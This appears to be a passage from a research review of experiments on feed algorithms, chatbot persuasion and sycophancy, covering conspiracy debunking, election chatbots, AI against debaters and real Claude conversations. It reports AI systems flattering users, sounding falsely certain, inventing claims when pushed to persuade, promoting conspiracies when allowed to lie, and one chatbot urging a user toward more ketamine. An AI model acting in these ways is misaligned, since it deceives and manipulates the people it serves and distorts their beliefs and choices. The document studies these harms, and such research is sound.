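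*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that feeds can change what people think as well as what they see. In 2023 the researchers paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study. But among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching it on moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take somebody from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. These users were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to express a negative view of the Ukrainian president. The switch did not detectably change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

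The difference may lie in whom people follow. Users who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, while those who switched it off kept the accounts they already followed, so their feeds went on showing much of the same material. If this is right, the Meta experiment began too late to detect the effect. But the finding rests on about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may respond differently from other users. Some of what lasted was also just the list of accounts people followed. That list is a platform setting, which they could have changed if they had thought of it, and is not quite a preference.

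Directly changing what a feed shows can also alter how people feel about political opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. In a group that saw 91 percent fewer of these posts for a week, warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In a second group that saw more of them, warmth fell by 2.5 degrees. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. While scrolling, the first group reported less anger and sadness and the second reported more, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

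A longer experiment found effects of a similar size. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. Even the ranking that added reliable news did not increase people's knowledge of the news. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers. They expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would adapt what they post.

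Social media feeds seem to change how people see each other more readily than how they behave. In an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, a feed designed to maximise engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the 2024 election and nearly 80 percent after it, compared with a chronological feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that users came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party, but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. A 16-year-old quoted by Mineo (2026), in *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, described a similar effect outside politics. Her feed was full of posts about marrying at 18 and having children by 20. She knew this wasn't everybody's reality, but it seemed as if it was supposed to be.

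Beliefs that people are still forming may be easier to change. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes an online experiment, not run on a real platform, in which simple changes to how posts were ranked substantially affected the beliefs participants formed. Some rankings made those beliefs more accurate, so the influence need not be harmful.

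Small average effects could also hide large effects on a few people, as in the chatbot experiment. If a feed made 2 percent of its users 25 degrees colder towards the other party and did not affect anyone else, the average would fall by only half a degree, which these experiments would probably miss. Piccardi and colleagues checked whether some groups reacted more strongly and found no significant differences, but Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test for such differences reliably.

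None of these experiments tested whether a recommender had learned to change people's tastes because doing so increased its reward. Researchers could test this by giving similar users two recommenders, one that maximises engagement in each session and one that maximises it over a whole month, and checking whether tastes drift further under the second and towards whatever earns more engagement. Outsiders could now run such a test, since the Bluesky team built its own feeds without needing a company's permission.

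## Experiments on how far AI conversation moves beliefs, 2023 to 2026

A feed influences people by choosing what they see. A chatbot can also argue with them, and researchers have now measured how much these arguments change people's beliefs. The largest experiment had almost 77,000 participants. The results are the best evidence there is on AI persuasion, though nearly all of it comes from people paid to take a survey.

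### How researchers measure a change of mind

Most of the experiments use the same design. Each participant rates a statement from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning complete agreement or certainty that it is true. Researchers then randomly assign participants to two groups. One group talks with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, while the control group usually chats with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone rates the statement again straight afterwards, and in some experiments once more weeks or months later.

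Suppose that 1,000 people's support for charging drivers to enter city centres starts at an average of 40. Those who hear the case for charging finish at 53, and those who talk about gardening finish at 41. The effect of the conversation is 12 points, which is the 13-point rise in the first group minus the one-point rise in the second. As with the feeds, a few people could have changed a lot without it showing in the average.

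A control group also can't rule out politeness. Participants who have spent ten minutes with a chatbot arguing for the charge can guess what the researchers are looking for, and may add a few points to their ratings to oblige them. The control group, who talked about gardening, have no such reason. Ratings taken months later are better evidence, as are decisions that cost participants money.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

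Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested the design on conspiracy beliefs, which evidence was not expected to change. Psychologists had often explained these beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as the need to feel in control. If that were the whole explanation, facts would do little to change them.

Participants described in their own words a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. The researchers passed this to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which tried to refute that evidence over three rounds of conversation. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the exchange took about eight minutes.

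In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who argued with the AI than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. More than a quarter of the AI group in the first experiment finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

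Those are the figures as first published. In 2026 *Science*, which had published the article, warned readers about problems in it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a code-merging error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset, and the article and the analysis had used different screening criteria. In September the researchers put corrected data in their public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the corrected samples of 748 and 1,346 people, the conversation still reduced belief by about 20 percent.

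Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Their replication matters because a reanalysis by the same team would not be very reassuring by itself. In another check, described in *Just the facts*, researchers varied the features of the conversation across eight groups totaling 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the variations. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, a team that includes all three of the original researchers, found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that short conversations also weaken belief in these theories, which have centuries of prejudice behind them.

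Deference to a machine does not seem to explain these results. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's arguments worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

Conversation with an AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Some talked to an AI that argued against the theory, and others to one that argued for it and was allowed to lie. Both AIs changed beliefs substantially, and the one arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterward.

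The truth had some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced very large changes in belief more often than arguing for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of a misleading conversation. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But these last two protections depend on whoever trains and instructs the AI, and participants' own judgement protected them less well than one would hope.

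### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest experiments, which compared 19 models on 707 British political issues. The 76,977 participants were UK adults, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models and their instructions to estimate how much each change added to the shift in opinion.

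| Change | Added shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Training a model with ten times as much computation | 1.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Using a second program to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from post-training, the work developers do after a model has learned from a huge body of text. Post-training includes the training on human approval that can produce sycophancy. In these experiments, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27 percent.

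For their own post-training, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would move the listener's beliefs. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful past conversations made almost no difference.

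These results make it less likely that only the companies with the largest models will have persuasive AI. A group with a modest budget could make a free model about as persuasive, and no company's safeguards would prevent it. The results are less informative about superintelligence. On the fitted trend, a hundred times more computation would add only about 3.2 points, but computation is a crude measure of intelligence, and the trend can't show whether persuasion has a ceiling.

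Personal information had little effect, despite earlier fears about "microtargeting", in which campaigns fit each message to the individual voter. The researchers tried three methods, and none added more than a point. The most elaborate ones used the participant's opinion, her explanation of it and nine facts such as her age and party. That is a lot for a campaign to know about a voter, but an assistant might learn far more from a year of a user's questions about her health, her manager and her mother.

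### Persuasion by quantity

The researchers also gave the models eight strategies, some of them from the psychology of persuasion, such as telling stories or restating an argument in terms of the listener's moral values. Supplying as much evidence as possible worked best. Restating the argument in moral terms did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, and so did "deep canvassing", a technique campaigners have used to change attitudes through long personal conversations.

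Information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, seems to have mattered most. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. It estimates that combining every helpful change would produce a shift of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The AI made 22.1 claims per conversation under the combined changes, compared with an average of 5.6. At 0.30 points each, the additional claims would account for about 5 of the extra 6.5 points.

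Across all the experiments, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. But in the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The newer GPT-4o was accurate 62 percent of the time when told to argue using facts, and 78 percent of the time when given other instructions. GPT-4.5 made more false claims than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released more than two years earlier.

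The evidence suggests that lying does not make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on these experiments and on the conspiracy studies, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing false ones.

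If Rand is right, companies could make persuasive chatbots much more honest with little loss of persuasiveness, provided enough true evidence supports the side they are arguing. Conspiracy theories mostly lack such evidence, which may be why instructing the AI promoting them to be accurate made it so much less persuasive.

### Voters in three countries

Opinions on policy may be easier to change than loyalty to a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) therefore tested chatbots that campaigned for candidates in real elections. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked with one of these chatbots. The Kamala Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Donald Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Waldron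 notes that the larger effect was about four times that of television-style advertisements in earlier American elections.

The effects were much larger elsewhere. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points, which Rand called "shockingly large". The effect also reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Nearly all Americans must have had a firm opinion of Trump by 2024, whereas most people in Massachusetts had probably thought little about psychedelics. That would explain the pattern, though the experiments did not test it.

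The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. The share of American participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. Supporters who talked to their own candidate's chatbot also became more likely to say they would vote at all, mainly if they had not already been certain they would.

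In Canada, the chatbot that argued for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his share of intended votes by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid them. This is better evidence than a correlation that information density makes a chatbot persuasive, because the researchers varied the use of facts themselves. It is not conclusive, because the same instruction made no significant difference to the effect of the chatbot that argued for his opponent, Mark Carney.

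In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although every chatbot had instructions to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, take this to mean that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge. Such gaps could make one side's chatbots less accurate without anyone intending it.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results count against the idea that a warning is enough to protect people.

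### AI against experts

None of this shows that AI persuades better than people do. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether it does in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, including the contest with champion debaters. The experiments involved 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, and the researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

The AI competed against skilled human persuaders. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the policy positions they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best-performing debater would win £1,000, and each conversation could earn a further bonus. The researchers also held a tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the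 AI for the same prizes. They also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations before the study.

| Human persuaders | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
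| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

An average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers estimated an effect for each of the 275 people who had competed in the first two experiments, and none did better than the AI. Among listeners who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 percent after talking to a human.

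For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, argue with it, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they used about 50% more claims. Their average shift rose by one point, which could have been chance.

The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. A debater's typical message had 54 words and took 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When it was limited to about 55 words and 92 seconds per message, the AI was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners rated its arguments nearly 12 points weaker and said they had learned less, but their sense that it understood them fell by only about half as much, and they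 found it more human.

These results fit the idea that AI persuades by making many claims. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. But slowing the AI changed its speed, output length and number of claims at once, so the comparison can't show that the number of claims alone made the difference.

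Speed seems to have decided the contest, and the chat program also slowed the humans down. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. The debaters managed about 34 words a minute, and people speak roughly four times as fast. In a spoken argument, an AI would have to slow down and a debater could speed up, which is closer to the condition in which they tied. The result therefore establishes that AI is better at persuading people in writing, but it does not establish the same for spoken arguments.

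Listeners in these conversations rely on the speaker's honesty much more than the word "persuasion" suggests. A listener can check one claim about the cost of prisons and reject it, but nobody can check 37 claims in about a quarter of an hour. She can still reject the conclusion, and the conversation doesn't bypass her judgement as a subliminal message would. But the listeners in these experiments were bad at noticing when they were wrong to rely on the speaker.

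### Giving away real money

Participants can change a rating without giving anything up, so the last experiment used money. Each of 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to an AI, some to one of 18 canvassers, and some to a chatbot about an unrelated subject. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years.

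Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave larger amounts. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had worked in an earlier experiment.

This is good evidence that the effects aren't just politeness towards researchers, though some people might give 21 pence to be polite. It is weaker evidence about decisions that matter more. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier to agree to than the regular payments that canvassers try to sign people up for, usually face to face.

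### Studies that found no advantage

However, *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises an older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that pooled the results of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. The meta-analysis found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing what people intended to do.

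This is largely consistent with the newer results. Huang and Wang published in 2023, so the systems in their experiments were older and mostly much less capable than those that beat the debaters. They also included systems such as AI newsreaders. Their finding is best read as a starting point from which the comparison has changed quickly.

The findings of *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) are harder to dismiss, because the study used large language models, the kind of AI at issue here. It tested whether tailoring a message to the individual or engaging them in conversation persuaded people more. Neither approach was clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues.

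The two bodies of evidence agree about tailoring the message to the person, since an advantage of 0.4 points is so small that only an enormous experiment could detect it. They disagree about whether a conversation persuades more than a single written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. That experiment is the larger one and deserves more weight. A conversation may also help only when it brings in new information, in which case an exchange that kept returning to the same few points would do no better than a written message.

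Even in the larger experiment, the short message had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. Anyone who can write or generate a good paragraph and get people to read it can therefore achieve much of the same persuasive effect as these systems.

People also resist some speakers more than others. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the consensus view among economists. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. People seem to object more to political bias than to AI authorship, which is roughly what Mercier's account of human vigilance would predict, since a partisan has an obvious reason to mislead them.

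### How much is left months later

The size of the first shift matters less if it soon disappears, and the experiments differ widely on this.

| Subject of the conversation | Time until the last check | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| British policy issues (GPT-4o) | 1 month | 36 to 42 percent |
| American presidential candidates | Over a month | A quarter to a third |
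| British policy issues (AI against experts) | 5 to 10 months | 14 percent |
| Donations to charity | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The estimate for presidential candidates is less reliable than it looks. Lin and colleagues checked whether people whose ratings moved during the conversation still had different ratings a month later, and concluded that about a third of the change had lasted. This method can find persistence where there is none. Suppose a participant whose settled view is 55 carelessly enters 50 at the start, then enters 55 both after the conversation and a month later. The method would count her as durably persuaded by the chatbot. A direct comparison of the two groups a month later put the remaining share at about a quarter and could not rule out zero.

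The longest follow-up provides more solid evidence. In September 2026, 2,782 listeners from the experiments with debaters and canvassers rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Politeness is unlikely to explain a difference that remained after five months or more, though it might explain some of the original 12.9 points.

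The loss also seems to slow down. If people kept losing about 60 percent of the effect every month, as they did in the first month with GPT-4o, less than a thousandth would remain after ten months, but 14 percent remained. The comparison is rough because the models and participants were different, but it suggests that a small part of the effect of a conversation lasts for a long time.

It is not clear why changes in beliefs about conspiracies lasted so much better. Perhaps people hear arguments from both sides about taxes and immigration every week and drift back to their earlier views. Few people hear new evidence about the moon landings, so someone who has given up a theory about them may have nothing to prompt a return to it. If so, whether a change lasts depends on what else people hear as well as on the conversation.

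### From a paid survey to an election

Rand thinks it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot at all outside an experiment. Vargiu and Nai add that voters in a real campaign meet many competing messages and can ignore any of them. These points help explain why Linch rates AI lower outside the laboratory.

People in the experiments with 19 models could stop after two exchanges and still receive full payment, but they stayed for seven on average, which offers some support for the opposite view. Many people apparently find a political conversation interesting once it has begun. Getting them to start one seems to be the problem, given the 1.7 percent reply rate that Tadepalli cites.

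A simple formula combines the three things that matter:

average shift = effect on those who talk × share that lasts × share who talk

With that reply rate and the figures from the contest against the experts, a campaign would get:

- Straight afterwards: 12.9 × 1 × 0.017 = 0.22 points
- Five to ten months later: 12.9 × 0.14 × 0.017 = 0.03 points

The same calculation works for votes. If a campaign messages a million Americans, 17,000 reply. If the chatbot switches the same share of them to its candidate as the pro-Harris chatbot did, 2.1 percent, that is about 360 people. If half of those people still support the candidate on election day, the campaign gains about 180 votes. At the rate of the strongest Canadian result, it would gain about 610.

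Gains this small could decide an election, but only very rarely. In Florida in 2000, where the official margin was 537 votes, a campaign that messaged all of the nearly six million voters would have gained roughly 1,000 votes on the American figures.

The formula also explains why researchers have had trouble finding effects in the field. Suppose a researcher picks voters at random for the chatbot to contact, surveys them all, and compares them with voters it did not contact. Ratings vary widely for other reasons, so assume a standard deviation of 25 points. She would need about 200,000 survey responses in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.22 points.

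A researcher running a field study would do far better to contact everyone first and then assign only those who reply, half to the persuasive chatbot and half to one that talks about something else. About 60 people in each group would be enough to detect a 12.9-point effect, and about 2,700 in each to detect the 1.9 points that remain months later. Until campaigns allow tests like this, a field study that finds no effect is weak evidence that AI persuasion fails outside the laboratory, because the chatbot may have persuaded most of the people it talked to but talked to very few.

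The calculation leaves out several factors that could change the result. People who answer a political message from a stranger probably care more about politics than others do, and may have firmer opinions. The opposing campaign may also use a chatbot. But people who change their minds can persuade their friends, and a campaign can message the same person more than once. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

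The largest omission is the assistants people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content varies much more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, so reach may matter more than persuasive skill. Suppose an assistant leans slightly to one side when voters ask it about politics, and one conversation moves each of them by 1.3 points, a tenth of the effect in the experiments. If half of all voters ask and 14 percent of the effect lasts, the average shift is 1.3 × 0.14 × 0.5, or 0.09 points, about three times what the campaign achieved.

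The 1.3-point figure is invented, and the true figure could be zero. These trials can't show what it is, because they measured the effect of a few minutes with an AI that had been told to persuade, while an assistant can talk with someone for months, usually without such instructions.

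## What long use does to people's picture of reality and of themselves, 2025 to 2026

Most people use an assistant for help with a letter, a rash or a quarrel, and any change in their beliefs along the way is unplanned. Studies of real conversations can show what happens in ordinary use, but only an experiment that randomly assigns people different assistants can show that an assistant caused a change.

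### A week of conversations with Claude

The study by Sharma and colleagues, published in January 2026, was the first large-scale search for what they call disempowerment in real conversations with an AI. The researchers examined 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for distortions in people's beliefs, value judgements and actions.

A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each form. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's drugs and explains her illness to her, and so could mislead her even if he never does. They rated the potential as severe if, for example, the AI confirmed a delusion about a government plot, or if the user trusted only the AI's moral judgement or handed it decisions in many areas of life.

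To protect privacy, AI models did most of the reading. A small Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance to the question, such as most technical work, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user writing that she regretted sending a message.

| Form | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
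|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Inauthentic value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None found |
| Actions at odds with one's values | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three forms, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. Joyce's evening with her assistant was closer to the conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

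Most often, the AI agreed too readily with what the user already believed, or sounded certain about things it couldn't know. It seldom invented anything. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Conversations that distorted beliefs tended to escalate. In one group of about 50, users had come to believe in elaborate plots or hidden romances, and some had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most still held these beliefs when the conversation ended. Users in another group had sent partners and relatives messages that the AI drafted, and many regretted it at once, with some writing "It wasn't me".

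In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms received more thumbs-up than average. So did those in which a user had adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only where users had taken actions or made judgments they seemed to regret. A company that relies on ratings would therefore miss the false beliefs, because users who hold them tend to be satisfied. Companies also use approval in training, which could make the problem worse. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested a standard scoring model used to train assistants, it neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged the kind of replies given in these conversations.

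The share of rated conversations with these problems rose during 2025, especially after May. The researchers could not say why. Newer models may have contributed, but more vulnerable people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have grown more willing to confide.

A single transcript doesn't show what the user believed a month earlier, whether she talked to anyone else afterwards, or what she did the next day. Someone who comes to regret a decision also has little reason to go back and tell the assistant. For these reasons, Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

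The rates could also be too high. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the AI's ratings fell within one level of the human's, but that counts it as agreement when one rates a conversation "moderate" and the other "severe". Because these events are so rare, wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 2,000 would be enough to produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about the figure for actual false beliefs. The rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude. They also can't show that Claude caused the beliefs, since a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him may well have thought so before the conversation.

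### Replies that take the user's side

Experiments can show what effects sycophancy has on people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster about half the time.

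In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, people with the endorsing AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. The effects were larger in two further experiments with invented conflicts. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received an endorsing one.

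It isn't clear how much of this was due to flattery. The flattering AI was compared with one that disapproved, so the gap could be partly due to criticism making people humbler. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral AI because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues built one for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), using a second program to remove any approving language from each reply. In their test with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with the sycophantic AI were no more likely to blame the other person, and no less likely to consider that person's point of view, than those who talked to the neutral one.

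So the main harm of flattery may be that people miss criticism they would otherwise have heard, which is still a real loss. If Joyce had complained about her manager to a blunt friend, the friend might have asked how many other promotions he was handling that month.

The evidence on confidence is mixed too. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people and four models. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. But in the everyday discussions studied in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between sycophantic and objective versions of the AI. Confidence fell in 14 percent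 of discussions with the objective version and 4 percent with the ordinary one, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weak. Participants also found the objective version less respectful.

Perhaps discussing a belief makes most people surer of it, whoever they talk to, and a flattering partner mainly removes the occasional useful doubt. That would fit both sets of results reasonably well, but not the politics experiments, where people may have had stronger views to reinforce.

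### Suggestions that appear while people write

An assistant can also influence people who never ask for its opinion. In 2023, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant that finished their sentences and was set to favour one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely as those without help to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they shared its view.

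A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, followed in 2026. In its first experiment, people wrote about standardised tests while an AI suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that their attitudes ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without the AI. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions.

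Participants in the second experiment had given their opinions weeks earlier, on topics such as fracking and the death penalty. Their attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. Neither warning them about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards made a difference. Most thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the assistant had affected them.

This result complicates the endorsement test, which asks whether people would stand by a change if they saw how it happened. These people heard how it happened and kept their new attitudes. But if they didn't believe the explanation applied to them, they didn't meet the test's condition of seeing how their own attitudes had changed.

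The researchers chose the bias in these experiments and measured attitudes straight after the writing. An ordinary assistant may have an unintended and probably weaker bias, but someone might write with the assistant every working day. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) studied repeated exposure on a much simpler task. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Contact with a biased AI increased the participants' own bias. Few people have strong convictions about such judgements, so political or religious beliefs may well be harder to change this way.

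### How a conversation can build a delusion

Early in 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut himself off from his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to ask whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

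In the process they study, a user proposes an idea, perhaps half seriously, and the chatbot affirms it. The user takes this as evidence, becomes more confident, then states the idea more firmly, which the chatbot affirms again. But the chatbot agreed because of what the user said, so its agreement is weak evidence about the world. Wittgenstein described a similar mistake, in which someone buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

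Chandra and colleagues turned this into a model. The user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices one of them, with a probability that matches her current belief. The chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, and she updates by the rules of probability. A given piece of evidence has a 3 in 5 chance of favouring the false claim if that claim is right, and a 2 in 5 chance if it is wrong. Each reply that favours it therefore multiplies her odds by

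(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5.

One such reply raises her belief in the false claim from 50 percent to 60 percent. A second raises it to 69 percent, and after five it is at 88 percent. It passes 99 percent once replies for the claim outnumber replies against it by twelve. As her belief grows, she also voices the claim more often, which gives the chatbot more chances to confirm it. At 60 percent belief, she voices it in 60 percent of rounds.

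The researchers ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Users hardly ever became 99 percent sure of the false claim with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was sycophantic in every reply and could make things up. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made random false claims did less harm than a sycophantic one, so agreement adds to the harm that errors do.

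Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth helps but doesn't solve the problem, because it can still choose which truths to mention. In the model, it picks from two facts in each round. If the user's claim is false, a truthful but flattering chatbot can still mention a fact that favours it 64 percent of the time (1 − (3/5)²), compared with 40 percent for an impartial one. As a result, a user who keeps voicing the false claim drifts towards believing it, whereas an impartial chatbot would gradually talk her out of it.

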